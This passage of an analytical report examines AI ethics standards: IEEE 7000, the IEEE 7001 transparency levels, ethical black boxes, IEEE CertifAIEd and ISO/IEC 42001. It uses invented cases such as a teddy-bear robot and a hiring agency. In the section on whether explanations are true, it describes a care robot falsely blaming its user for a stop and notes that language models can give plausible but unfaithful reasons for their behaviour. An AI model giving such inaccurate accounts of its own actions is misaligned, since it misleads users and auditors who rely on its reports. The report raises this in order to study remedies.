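The pass mark is 54 out of 60 so that a pass is fairly good evidence that more than 80 per cent of such adults understand the screen. If only 80 per cent did, the chance of reaching 54 would be about 3 per cent, compared with nearly 7 per cent for a pass mark of 53.

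Statistics cannot determine whether 80 per cent is enough when up to one patient in five might still agree to something they do not understand, and the standard leaves that decision to the organisation. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend agreeing minimum thresholds with stakeholders, because otherwise some companies will do as little as possible. The test covers only comprehension. A clear screen can still pressure people to agree, so the team would need another test for whether patients can easily refuse.

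Some requirements don't need a number. In the same case, the value of equality led to the idea that doctors should not see a patient's insurance status, because it might affect the care they give. A tester can check this by looking at the doctor's screen.

### Designing for higher risks

Most requirements can go through ordinary design work, in which the team considers threats briefly and tests prototypes. Spiekermann and Winkler reserve a more thorough procedure for values that the law protects and for likely harm to people's life or health. Privacy in a telemedicine service calls for the thorough procedure because a company can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a serious breach of the GDPR.

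In this procedure, the team first asks what would happen to each group of stakeholders if the system failed to meet a requirement, for example if patients' diagnoses became public. The answer determines how much protection the requirement needs. Next, the team lists threats. Security engineers often estimate the probability of each threat, but this is rarely possible for threats to values such as honesty, so the team need only judge whether a threat is realistic. Engineers then choose a control of appropriate strength, and record and endorse the remaining risk.

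Winkler warns that this stage cannot repair mistakes made earlier, and uses the Boeing 737 Max as an example. Boeing wanted to save fuel with larger engines, which changed how the aircraft flew, but also wanted to avoid extra pilot training. Its engineers did assess the risk of the software meant to reconcile the two aims, but they judged a crash unlikely and built it without redundancy, and two aircraft crashed.

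The value register records the whole chain from core value to control, with a number for each link. It also records who took part, who disagreed and which executives and engineers signed. Spiekermann and Winkler contrast this with Volkswagen, where it took months to find out who had decided to build the software that cheated emissions tests. An auditor could use the register to trace a feature back to the value behind it, or to find a highly ranked value that led to no feature. After launch, the team adds harms it did not foresee and repeats the relevant steps.

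### Results from the university studies

In the telemedicine case, the analysis had suggested that the service would depend on doctors' support and that ratings might create distrust among them. The start-up's chief executive received this feedback a year into the project and did not want to hear it. After another year of talks, the doctors' associations declined to cooperate and the chief executive gave up the idea of ratings. The method seems to have identified the main obstacle in advance. But this is a single case, described by the people who gave the advice, and a few conversations with doctors might have revealed the same problem.

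*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) made a more systematic comparison. Participants planned a smart teddy bear, a food-delivery app for bicycle couriers and a telemedicine system, using either the three ethical questions or product roadmapping, a common planning method that focuses on technical features. The ethical questions produced more than three times as many ideas about values, and those ideas were more original and covered more kinds of value. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because the ethical questions are about values and roadmapping is mostly about features. The study also measured only ideas, and a company might not act on any of them.

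In an experiment by Winkler, working from values as IEEE 7000 defines them led to fewer functional requirements (statements of what a system has to do) than working from goals or from user requirements. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.005 and p = 0.008). Fewer requirements are not necessarily worse, but the result suggests that having many ideas about values does not automatically lead to many features. Winkler also points out that a proper comparison would require developing the same software twice in parallel, with and without such a method, which nobody has done.

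### Use outside the university

UNICEF tried the method on Yoma, a platform that supports young people in Africa. In an interview with Spiekermann, the platform's chief technology officer estimated that the method would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and said he would use it again. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* reports that BMW has also tested the standard successfully, but does not explain what success meant.

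The Austrian IT consultancy msg Plaut used IEEE 7000 for a new business process system with an AI assistant at Austria's largest private education provider. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder, the consultancy's head of requirements engineering, describes workshops held at the start of the project to find risks and discuss concerns, including those of the works council, which represents the staff. Schröder says the workshops built trust and the client valued the chance to speak openly. These benefits are plausible, particularly for staff who may worry that an AI assistant will monitor them. But Schröder gives no measurements and no example of a requirement that changed, and both msg Plaut and IEEE have an interest in promoting the standard.

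The City of Vienna made the standard part of its 2023 strategy agenda, according to WU Vienna. The programme for a June 2024 event at the university included a talk on value-based engineering at the city (Meetup, *Digital humanism in practice*, 2024). This is evidence of political commitment and some activity, but not of better services.

In IEEE Software's *Insights* column, Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025) published interviews about how the standard was developed and first adopted. Interviews can show how early adopters experienced the process, but not what they would have built without it. The column's guest author, Bärbel Bohr, is probably the Barbara Bohr who belonged to the standard's working group, so the article may not be entirely independent of the people who wrote the standard.

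Most of the evidence on IEEE 7000 comes from people with a stake in it. Spiekermann and Winkler both belonged to the working group, and Bednar was Spiekermann's doctoral student. That does not make their findings wrong, and they are frank about the telemedicine failure, but a study by researchers with no connection to the standard would be more useful than another case study from Vienna.

### Cost

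Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge that the method takes more time than many project budgets allow. A company needs a value lead, preferably a permanent one, and may have to pay stakeholder representatives. It may also have to give up a cheap supplier that refuses access to its systems, or build the component itself. This would be hard for a company like the telemedicine start-up, which had a budget for five people.

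Their main reply is that using the method early avoids expensive changes later and leads to better ideas. In 2022, Spiekermann and Winkler added that the method detects ten times as much potential harm as ordinary development. However, they do not estimate its cost, so a manager cannot weigh it against these benefits. They also say that organisations must commit sufficient time and resources, whereas the introduction to the standard mentions this commitment only as one of several policies that make the standard easier to apply.

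### Dependence on the value lead

Much of the result depends on the judgement of one person, the value lead. When a participant in the telemedicine study worried that patients would lie to get sick notes, the value lead had to decide that the worry concerned honesty as well as accountability. The team identified core values by counting how often participants mentioned each value, but Spiekermann and Winkler advise value leads to trust their own judgement over the count, since an essential value may come up only once.

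Participants have to name the values they care about, the value lead has to confirm the groups with them, and the register shows how each requirement came about. These safeguards make the value lead's judgement visible, but another value lead might still reach a different result. Two value leads could test this by sorting the same answers independently and comparing the core values they arrive at. The telemedicine study reports no such test.

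### No minimum for any value

The most serious weakness of IEEE 7000 is probably that it doesn't require any value to take priority. A company can follow every step, learn that its service threatens privacy, and still rank privacy below convenience. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that law and human rights agreements set an outer limit, that executives have to sign the ranking, and that the team has to consider abandoning the project on ethical grounds. In the fashion shop, a check against the law would move privacy up the ranking even if customers cared more about helpfulness.

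These replies work best where the law is already clear, but the company would have had to comply with the law anyway. Elsewhere, the criterion requires only that the organisation "considers" ethical guidelines, so it can meet the criterion without following them. Spiekermann and Winkler also appeal to Scheler's view that values have a natural order. In this order, respect, for example, ranks above efficiency because it is worth having for its own sake. This would provide a minimum of sorts, but only for people who accept Scheler's philosophy, and the seven criteria do not mention it.

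The start-up's chief executive overruled the researchers' advice, and nothing in the process prevented this. It is not clear that the process should have, since equal access to good doctors is a respectable value to put first. Customers and journalists can at least hold a company to a public ranking of its values.

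## Setting measurable levels for transparency, bias and other properties

IEEE 7000 lets each company decide how well its system must support a value. Five other standards in the 7000 series each cover a narrower subject, and IEEE 7001, on transparency, has the clearest scale. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and the reasoning behind it. IEEE published the final text in March 2022.

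The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. The information can come from the system or its designers, so a manual counts as well as a spoken explanation. The standard applies to any system that makes decisions in response to input, including robots, chatbots and credit-scoring software.

### A separate scale for each group

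A child with a robot toy needs different information from an engineer who investigates why the toy caught fire. IEEE 7001 therefore has five scales, each running from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for five groups of people:

- End users need to understand what the system does and why.
- Bystanders and the general public need to know that they are dealing with a machine. At level 1 the system identifies itself as one, and higher levels add warnings about the data it collects.
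- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system. The lowest level requires documents, and higher levels may require source code and details of the training data.
- Accident investigators need a record of what happened.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need evidence of how the maker behaved, such as a certified quality management system (level 1), an ethical risk assessment (level 2) or complete audit trails (level 4).

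The working group wrote level 1 to match what well-designed systems already offered, and deliberately made the higher levels difficult. Each level describes a feature, and the assessor only has to decide whether the system demonstrably has it. This makes the test objective, but it does not measure quality, so an excellent manual earns no more credit than a mediocre one.

The minimum for compliance is very low, since a system needs to reach only level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that just calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and want companies to publish its level for every group.

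### Specifying a level and checking it

A company can use the scales before it designs a system, to specify the levels it wants, or afterwards, to check which levels the system meets. In both cases somebody has to decide which level is enough, because the standard does not set one. Winfield and colleagues recommend basing this decision on an ethical risk assessment, for instance using BS 8611.

In one example specification, an imaginary company called nextVac plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. It chooses transparency level 3 for accident investigators, so the robot will log its main decisions. Level 4 would also require the reasons for those decisions, which nextVac considers unnecessary because the robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn. Users get a manual and an interactive guide but no spoken explanations, since warning lights and sounds are enough for a vacuum cleaner.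 Writing down why a higher level is unnecessary is probably the most useful part of the specification, because a customer can then disagree with the reason.

They then assess RoboTED, the imaginary teddy bear whose ethical hazards Winfield and Winkle had examined earlier. The table shows its scores for two of the five groups. The wording for users comes from the late draft that Schor, Norval and colleagues tested with designers in *Mind The Gap* (2024). Winfield and colleagues shortened the wording for investigators and adapted it for robots.

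| Level | Feature for end users | RoboTED | Feature for accident investigators | RoboTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with scenarios | Yes | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident | Yes |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Yes | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements | Yes |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done | No | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions | No |
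| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what it does in a given situation | No | The reasons for those decisions | No |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | No | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | No |

RoboTED therefore scores 1 and 2 for users and 2 for investigators. The score for users has two numbers because their levels do not build on each other, so a designer may offer the interactive guide without the manual. For investigators, level 2 includes level 1.

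This assessment assumes that the makers have added the data logger that Winfield and Winkle recommended. Without it, RoboTED would score 0 for investigators but would still comply with IEEE 7001, because it comes with a manual.

### The ethical black box

The logger in RoboTED is a simple version of what Winfield and several co-authors call an ethical black box, after the aircraft flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offers a draft standard for one that anyone can use for free. Level 3 for investigators in IEEE 7001 requires a log that follows an existing standard, but in 2021 there was no such standard for robots in general. The draft could help fill that gap.

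The black box is meant to store data from the robot's sensors, the commands to its motors, the positions they actually reached and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Each record has a date and time, and a checksum that helps reveal corrupted data. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, each new record replaces the oldest one, so investigators have to secure the recorder quickly if the robot is still running. A recorder with room for 86,400 records that writes one every second would hold the last 24 hours. An aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may keep only 30 seconds.

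One weakness of the draft is that it requires very little. In the records of the robot's operation, the only required fields are the robot's clock time and the checksum. Sensor readings, movements and decisions are optional, perhaps because robots differ so much in their equipment. A maker could follow the draft and still produce a log that would be useless after an accident. To reach level 3 of IEEE 7001, the maker would have to fill in several of the optional fields.

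*Robot Accident Investigation* uses an invented case to show how investigators might use the data. Rose, an elderly woman who lives with a care robot, falls off a chair in her kitchen. The robot should call for help but does not, and a paramedic later sees it moving around the flat for no apparent reason. The investigators interview Rose, her neighbour, the paramedic and the cleaner, and then read the black box. The log contains no sign of the fall, but it shows that the robot's connection to the smart-home hub had been intermittent for 24 hours, that its camera and other sensors were producing faulty data, and that the robot had asked aloud for help with the connection.

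The investigators then draw a graph of causes and test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall. It failed to raise the alarm because almost every way of detecting the fall, including Rose's alarm bracelet, depended on the same hub. Their recommendations include adding a backup connection over the mobile network and reporting connection faults to an engineer instead of announcing them to Rose.

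The log could not have shown that the cleaner wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors. The investigators learned this from her. The case also shows how hard it is to decide in advance what to record. The lost connection was the decisive fact, but network status is not on the level 2 list in the table and is optional in the draft standard. A level 2 log would have shown the problem only through the robot's spoken requests for help. Rose's accident is fictional, so it illustrates the method but does not show how well it works. The researchers planned to test it on staged accidents with real robots and volunteers.

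### Bias, failure, well-being and empathy

The other four standards give an auditor less to measure. IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, centres on a "bias profile", according to IEEE's working group. The group wants developers to reduce harmful bias but also to consider where bias is useful. A medical system, for example, may need to treat men and women differently. The standard also includes guidelines for setting the limits within which developers have designed and validated an algorithm, and for telling users about those limits (IEEE, 2024). If a company has tested its recruitment software only on applicants for office jobs, a hospital should know this before using it to select nurses.

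IEEE's summary also mentions criteria for choosing validation data, but no maximum amount of bias. Two developers could each document a threshold carefully and still disagree about whether the same software is acceptable. Suppose the software shortlists 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of equally qualified women. A developer who allows a gap of ten percentage points would accept this result, but one who requires the women's rate to be at least 90 per cent of the men's would reject it, because it is only 80 per cent.

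IEEE 7009 covers what happens when a system fails. For example, a delivery robot that loses its satellite signal might stop safely on the pavement or dangerously in the middle of a road. The scope text on StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* includes procedures for testing and certifying how safely a system fails, rated "on a scale from weak to strong", with instructions for improving a poor result. This scale would be the closest equivalent to IEEE 7001's levels, but the abstract of the published standard (IEEE, 2024) mentions only methods and tools for developing fail-safe mechanisms, so the working group may have dropped or weakened it. Even a scale would not specify how strong a delivery robot's mechanism has to be.

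The working group did at least look for evidence. Wallace's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* introduces a public collection of the research literature the group used.

IEEE 7010 helps developers assess how a system affects human well-being. Because it is a recommended practice, it sets no threshold that a system must meet. It recommends that a plan for collecting data address issues such as privacy, coercion and "nudging" (steering people's choices without forbidding any). The developer of a fitness app, for instance, might consider whether its reminders make users anxious.

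IEEE 7014 covers systems that recognise or imitate emotions, such as a companion robot that tells its owner it missed her. Auditors can ask about the ethical hazards it lists, but it leaves developers to decide how much imitation of emotion is too much.

Of the five standards, only IEEE 7001 clearly defines levels that an outsider can apply without asking the developer where the threshold is. It can do so because its levels depend on whether a system has a given feature. A committee would find it much harder to agree on an acceptable amount of bias or distress for every system.

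### IEEE CertifAIEd

IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The published outline of the bias criteria (IEEE, 2022) states that it is "not a consensus standard". CertifAIEd is therefore not certification against IEEE 7001 or 7003, although the subjects overlap.

An assessment begins by rating the system's possible impact as low, medium or high, and a higher impact brings more requirements. The company then supplies evidence for each requirement, and the assessor usually scores it from 1 ("does not meet requirements") to 5. The normal pass mark is 3, but particularly risky elements may need a higher score. A pass also requires that there are no critical findings.

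One requirement is to monitor the system's behaviour after launch and have a plan for intervening if it becomes unacceptably biased. The evidence includes test results, a way of recording users' complaints, and the trigger for an intervention, with a justification for the bias threshold. The developer still chooses the threshold, but an outsider can reject the justification, which is an improvement on a self-declaration. The scores are more subjective than IEEE 7001's levels, though, because two assessors could easily disagree on whether a justification deserves a 2 or a 3.

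IEEE writes the criteria, authorises the assessors and awards the mark, whereas different organisations usually do these jobs in the certification of management systems. IEEE also offers the training that leads to a lead assessor's credential. It has an obvious interest in the programme's growth.

The product mark covers the system that the assessors examined. IEEE sells a separate certificate for individuals who pass an exam, as ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications* reports, but a supplier that employs such people does not necessarily have a certified product. *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City*, an account of the framework's use in Vienna, says the product certificate states that the product meets the criteria. An earlier IEEE page describes the certificate and mark more modestly, as evidence of an organisation's "effort" to provide a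 more trustworthy system.

Vienna is the best-known customer. IEEE quotes Peter Weinelt, the city's deputy director general, as saying that Vienna had its programme "ethically certified" because data protection has to come first when using AI. The quotation comes without scores or findings, so other cities cannot tell from it which requirements Vienna met easily and which it barely passed. Publishing the scores would make the certificate much more informative and show whether assessors ever give a score of 2.

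### Whether the explanation is true and useful

Measurable levels appeal to auditors because they replace an argument about ethics with a check that two people can repeat. But the check may miss what matters, such as whether a robot's explanation is true. For example, a care robot might stop in a corridor because of a faulty sensor. When its user presses the "why did you just do that?" button, the robot answers that she was in its way. An auditor who tries the button would still get an explanation and record level 3 for users.

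The definition of transparency in IEEE 7001 excludes this, since false information is not honest. But to catch the robot's mistake, the auditor would need a log of the reasons for its decisions, which is level 4 on the scale for accident investigators. The scales are independent of each other, so a robot can have the button but no log.

In 2021, Winfield and colleagues judged levels 3 and 4 for users to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. Chatbots now answer "why" and "what if" questions fluently, which makes the problem worse, because a language model can give a plausible reason whether or not it describes what caused the behaviour. Other systems are less advanced. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of systems that change their own behaviour as they run, uses a different scale, from 0 to 5. It found no working approach above level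 2, at which a system recognises that its behaviour needs explaining and explains it without being asked. Even a system at level 5 could explain itself incorrectly.

One remedy is to make accuracy a separate requirement. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) does this for a traffic management system that gives explanations to people at an intersection. Someone who asks for an explanation in order to cross safely needs a correct one, and the system should be able to prove that the explanation is correct. A robot's black box could provide such proof if it recorded reasons, and an auditor could compare a sample of the robot's spoken explanations with the log. The robot should not use the log to answer questions, because the rule is that data flow only from the robot to the black box. Winfield and colleagues list such answers among the benefits of the black box, but admit the conflict in a footnote.

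An accurate explanation may still be useless. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers, using two scenarios from the standard's own appendix: a video site that moderates content and a lender that scores loan applicants. The standard recommends the first three levels for users in both scenarios, and each designer judged one of them. Four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. One said that rejected applicants need to know how to improve their credit score, and that an explanation without this information would only frustrate them. Another imagined a malicious engineer picking the most offensive of several true reasons for refusing a loan.

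The interviews also raise some doubt about how measurable the levels are. A software engineer with 30 years' experience felt unable to say whether a system had met level 1, because "accessible information" depends on who the users are and what they need to know. In the accompanying survey, 16 of 32 designers rated level 2 as difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3, although the levels are supposed to become more demanding. The sample was small, and Schor and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks. They also asked designers but not users, who might appreciate an explanation more than designers expect.

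Researchers can ask users how transparent they find a robot. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire for this, which also covers how predictable the robot seems. An online study by Zhong, Fraile and colleagues suggested that transparency policies can increase the effectiveness of a robot that gives medical recommendations. Both measures usefully complement a checklist, but a robot that gives confident, false explanations could do well on either. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

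They defend the standard by arguing that an honest statement of what a system lacks is valuable in itself, even when nobody yet knows how to provide it. A hospital that sees a robot score 0 for transparency to accident investigators can refuse to buy it or insist on a logger. They also did not intend the general standard to cover everything. IEEE (2021) calls it an "umbrella" from which more specific standards, such as ones for vehicles or healthcare, might develop. A healthcare standard could define what patients need to know and how to test whether they have understood it.

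This is a good defence of the low scores. A score of 0 reliably shows a problem, because a missing feature cannot be accurate or useful. A high score is weaker evidence that the explanations are good, so where a wrong explanation could hurt someone, an auditor should also check some explanations against the log and ask users to predict what the system will do next.

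## Building an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, whereas most of the IEEE 7000 series deals with one system at a time. It applies to companies that only use AI as well as to those that develop it. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and an annex lists 38 controls, which are measures that affect a risk, such as testing a system before launch. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts the text unchanged.

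ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause titles and much of its wording with ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. A company that already follows either standard can therefore extend its existing audits and document controls to AI instead of building a second system. As Dhiman notes, the three standards also share the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle. Clauses 4 to 7 cover planning and preparation, clause 8 the work itself, clause 9 checks and clause 10 corrections. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits these clauses into 159 audit questions.

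### Scope, leadership and support

Suppose a recruitment agency has developed its own software to shortlist job applicants for employers. Under clause 4, it first identifies its role, as both developer and user, and the relevant outside circumstances, such as employment law and competition. It then lists the interested parties, including employers, applicants and regulators, and their requirements. Finally, it decides "which of these requirements will be addressed" by the management system. Applicants may want to know why the software rejected them, for example, but the agency can leave that requirement out of the system.

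The agency also chooses the scope of the management system and writes it down. The scope can be a single part of the agency, in which case "top management" means the people who run that part. The agency could include the shortlisting software and leave out a chatbot that interviews candidates, if it has considered the circumstances and requirements it identified earlier.

Clause 5 requires top management to issue an AI policy, provide resources, and assign someone to ensure that the management system conforms to the standard. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system, but it does not have to mention fairness or any other ethical value.

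Clause 7, on support, requires people whose work affects the AI to be competent, with evidence such as training records, and to know the AI policy. The agency also has to control its documents, for instance by tracking versions, so that an auditor can find out when someone changed a rule.

### Planning for risk

The agency makes most of its decisions with ethical consequences under clause 6. The clause requires it to set risk criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, but contains no figures and no list of things that are always unacceptable.

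Next, the agency designs a risk assessment procedure that gives "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. The procedure has to identify risks, estimate their consequences and, where applicable, their likelihood, and compare the resulting level of risk with the criteria. The agency then prioritizes the risks that need treatment.

The standard also requires the agency to set AI objectives, which must be consistent with the policy and, if practicable, measurable. The agency chooses the objectives itself, and might aim to fill vacancies faster, receive fewer complaints or treat men and women equally.

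### Ethics without a list of hazards

BS 8611 defines an ethical risk as the probability of a harm. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. In its risk assessment, an organisation looks for risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. An agency whose only objective is speed could therefore leave unfair rejections out of its assessment unless they slowed it down, for example through lawsuits.

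*AI Cards (2024)*, a proposal for documenting AI systems and their risks, criticises the companion standard ISO/IEC 23894 for defining risk without relation to possible harm to individuals. This criticism of the definition is fair, and it also applies to ISO/IEC 42001, which defines risk in essentially the same way. But when the agency analyses a risk under clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001, it has to assess the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself.

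Clause 6 also requires a separate AI system impact assessment, which is the main way the management system accounts for harm to people. The agency must determine how the software's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, taking into account where people use it. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. Dhiman describes the impact assessment as a duty for systems with high potential impact, but the clause contains no such limit.

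Annex B recommends that an organisation consider whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, universal human rights, or society as a whole. The organisation should also take account of groups with particular needs, such as children, elderly people and workers. Possible areas of impact include fairness, privacy, accessibility and financial consequences.

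These headings are much broader than BS 8611's 20 hazards. Deception, addiction and dehumanisation do not appear by name, so the maker of a companion robot would have to identify them itself under "psychological well-being". The maker could use the table from BS 8611 to do this, because ISO/IEC 42001 allows organisations to draw on other frameworks. Using both documents would probably produce a better impact assessment than using either alone.

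The standard leaves much open, as its guidance on fairness shows. If an organisation chooses fairness as an objective, it should build it into the system's specification, data, training and tests, and adjust the model and data until performance and fairness are "acceptable for the use case". The standard does not define fairness or suggest how to measure it. Annex C lists 11 possible objectives, including fairness, and seven sources of risk, but this annex is only for information.

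### The 38 controls

Once the agency knows which risks it wants to reduce, it chooses controls. It then has to compare them with the list in Annex A to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one. The 38 controls in the annex fall into nine groups. There are ten control objectives, because the group on the life cycle has two, although Dhiman counts nine.

| Group in Annex A | Controls | Example |
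|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools, computers and people a system needs |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document effects on individuals and groups |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Define tests for the system and criteria for their use |
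| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Give people a way to report harmful effects |
| A.9 Use of AI | 3 | Use the system only as intended |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities among the companies involved |

Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something, and none sets a numerical limit. Some are more substantial than they look. For example, Annex B recommends that the process for reporting concerns offer confidentiality or anonymity, have staff with the power to investigate, and protect people from reprisals. An engineer at the agency who thought the software was unfair to women could find such a process very useful.

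Although Annex B is formally a binding part of the standard, it consists almost entirely of recommendations. An organisation has to consider them, but it does not have to record which ones it followed or explain why it rejected the others.

### The statement of applicability

The organisation does have to explain its choice of controls. It does so in the statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or leaving out each one. All identified risks have to be reflected there too. Here are some entries that the invented agency might write:

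| Control | Adopted? | Agency's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.4, effects on individuals | Yes | The software affects people's chances of getting a job |
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Yes | The agency needs to know whom the software selects |
| A.7.5, data provenance | Yes | Records of past hiring may contain old prejudices |
| A.4.5, computing resources | No | The software runs on an ordinary office computer |
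| A.8.3, external reporting of harmful effects | No | The risk assessment found no unacceptable risk to applicants |
| Monthly comparison of selection rates by sex | Yes, added by the agency | Annex A has no specific control for this |

The controls use the word "shall", but they bind only organisations that adopt them. The standard mentions two possible reasons for leaving out a control: the organisation did not find it necessary in its risk assessment, or no law or other external rule requires it. A company that buys finished software could reasonably leave out the control on data for developing AI, because it does not develop AI.

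The agency's reason for leaving out computing resources seems harmless. Its reason for leaving out external reporting is more worrying, because applicants would lose an obvious way to tell the agency about unfair treatment. Yet that reason takes the form the standard suggests, since it relies on the risk assessment, which uses criteria the agency set itself. If those criteria are lenient, the agency can leave out controls as well as excuse bad results.

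An organisation can leave out controls in this way, but not the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. Some controls repeat those requirements, so if the agency rejected the control that calls for an impact assessment process, it would still have to carry out impact assessments under clauses 6 and 8.

### Operation, review and correction

Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans. The organisation must put its controls into practice, monitor whether they work, and repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed. It must also control relevant products and services from outside, so the agency could not ignore a fault in a language model just because it rents the model from another company.

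Clause 9 requires the organisation to decide what to measure, when and how, and to evaluate the results. The organisation must also conduct internal audits to check whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own rules. The auditors have to be objective and impartial, which could be difficult in a small agency where everyone has worked on the software, but the agency may hire an outsider. Top management must also review the whole system, including audit results, earlier corrections and changes in what interested parties need.

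Clause 10 deals with nonconformities. Suppose an internal audit finds that the agency released a new version of its software without an impact assessment. The agency has to correct the mistake, deal with any consequences, and look for the cause and for similar cases. If the release checklist did not mention impact assessments, the agency might add them and later check that staff use the new list.

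A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, so harm to a person does not necessarily count as one. If the software unfairly rejects a good applicant but works within the agency's criteria, this clause may not require the agency to correct anything. Similarly, the duty of continual improvement applies to the management system, so the agency could improve its record-keeping every year without changing how the software treats women.

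### What the two companion standards add

ISO/IEC 42001 gives little guidance on how to carry out an impact assessment, and ISO/IEC 42005 supplies much of what is missing. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers who should take part, when to do the assessment, and what to record about the system, its data, the people it affects, and its benefits and harms. It also includes a template and a classification of harms and benefits.

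The advice on timing is that an organisation should consider a new assessment when the system's data, performance, users or purpose change, or when the organisation moves into a new country or sector. It should do the assessment before making the change. For instance, if the agency wanted to use its software in a country with a different school system, it should first check whether the software can correctly interpret applicants' qualifications.

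An organisation with hundreds of AI systems may not want to assess all of them in full. The draft suggests a short preliminary assessment to decide which ones need further assessment. The organisation should then write down what it means by "high-risk". The draft also defines a "sensitive use" as one that can have a significant adverse impact on people or societies, which probably includes shortlisting applicants. The organisation sets the threshold for sensitive uses. *A New Blueprint for Legal and Commercial Leaders Navigating AI Risk and Governance*, a summary of the published standard by the law firm CMS, says the threshold should reflect the law, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art.

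ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), covers risk management as a whole. It follows the clauses of ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and adds comments about AI where needed. It adds nothing to several of the general principles, but includes much more on involving stakeholders and on systems that change as they learn. It also warns that some standards use "risk" for both good and bad deviations from objectives while others use it only for harm, which often confuses people.

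Its suggestion that stakeholders can help define criteria for fairness would matter to the agency. The agency could ask applicants, or an organisation that represents them, how large a difference between men and women they would accept. But both companion standards contain only guidance, and ISO/IEC 42001 refers to ISO/IEC 23894 in notes and informative text, not in its requirements. The agency could therefore conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without consulting anyone about its criterion.

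### A hiring tool that favours men

These figures are also invented. The agency's software has assessed 10,000 men and 10,000 equally qualified women. It shortlisted 3,000 of the men (30 per cent) and 2,100 of the women (21 per cent), so the women's selection rate is 0.70 of the men's. In this example, no law or contract sets a minimum ratio. The table compares what the agency has to do if it sets its own minimum at 0.65 or at 0.80.

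| Step | Clause | Criterion of 0.65 | Criterion of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set risk criteria | 6.1.1 | Record 0.65 | Record 0.80 |
| Assess the impact on people | 6.1.4 and 8.4 | Record that the software shortlists 900 fewer women than it would at the men's rate | Record the same |
| Assess the risk | 6.1.2 and 8.2 | 0.70 is above the minimum, so the risk is acceptable | 0.70 is below the minimum, so the risk needs treatment |
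| Treat the risk | 6.1.3 | No change to the software is necessary | Choose a treatment and controls, update the statement of applicability and write a treatment plan |
| Approve what remains | 6.1.3 | Management accepts the remaining risk | Management accepts the remaining risk |
| Check the treatment | 8.3 | Nothing to check for this risk | Verify that the treatment works, and review it if it does not |

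With the lower criterion, the agency meets clause 6.1.1 because 0.65 separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. It also has to show that its assessment is valid, which depends partly on the number of applicants. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.67 to 0.73, which is entirely above 0.65. With 1,000 in each group, the interval would be about 0.60 to 0.82, and the agency could not be sure that the software met even the lower criterion.

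The impact assessment requires the agency to examine the effect on women and take it into account, but not to reach a particular conclusion. The agency does not have to tell the applicants, because it decides which interested parties may see the result.

The agency may even have measured the ratio first and then chosen 0.65 so that the software would pass. No clause explicitly forbids this, although an auditor might notice it from the dates on the documents. The agency's own promises are a stronger constraint, because its risk assessment has to be "aligned with" its AI policy and objectives. If the agency promised equal treatment of men and women in that policy, an auditor could argue that 0.65 contradicts the promise. The auditor could not make that argument if the policy were vaguer.

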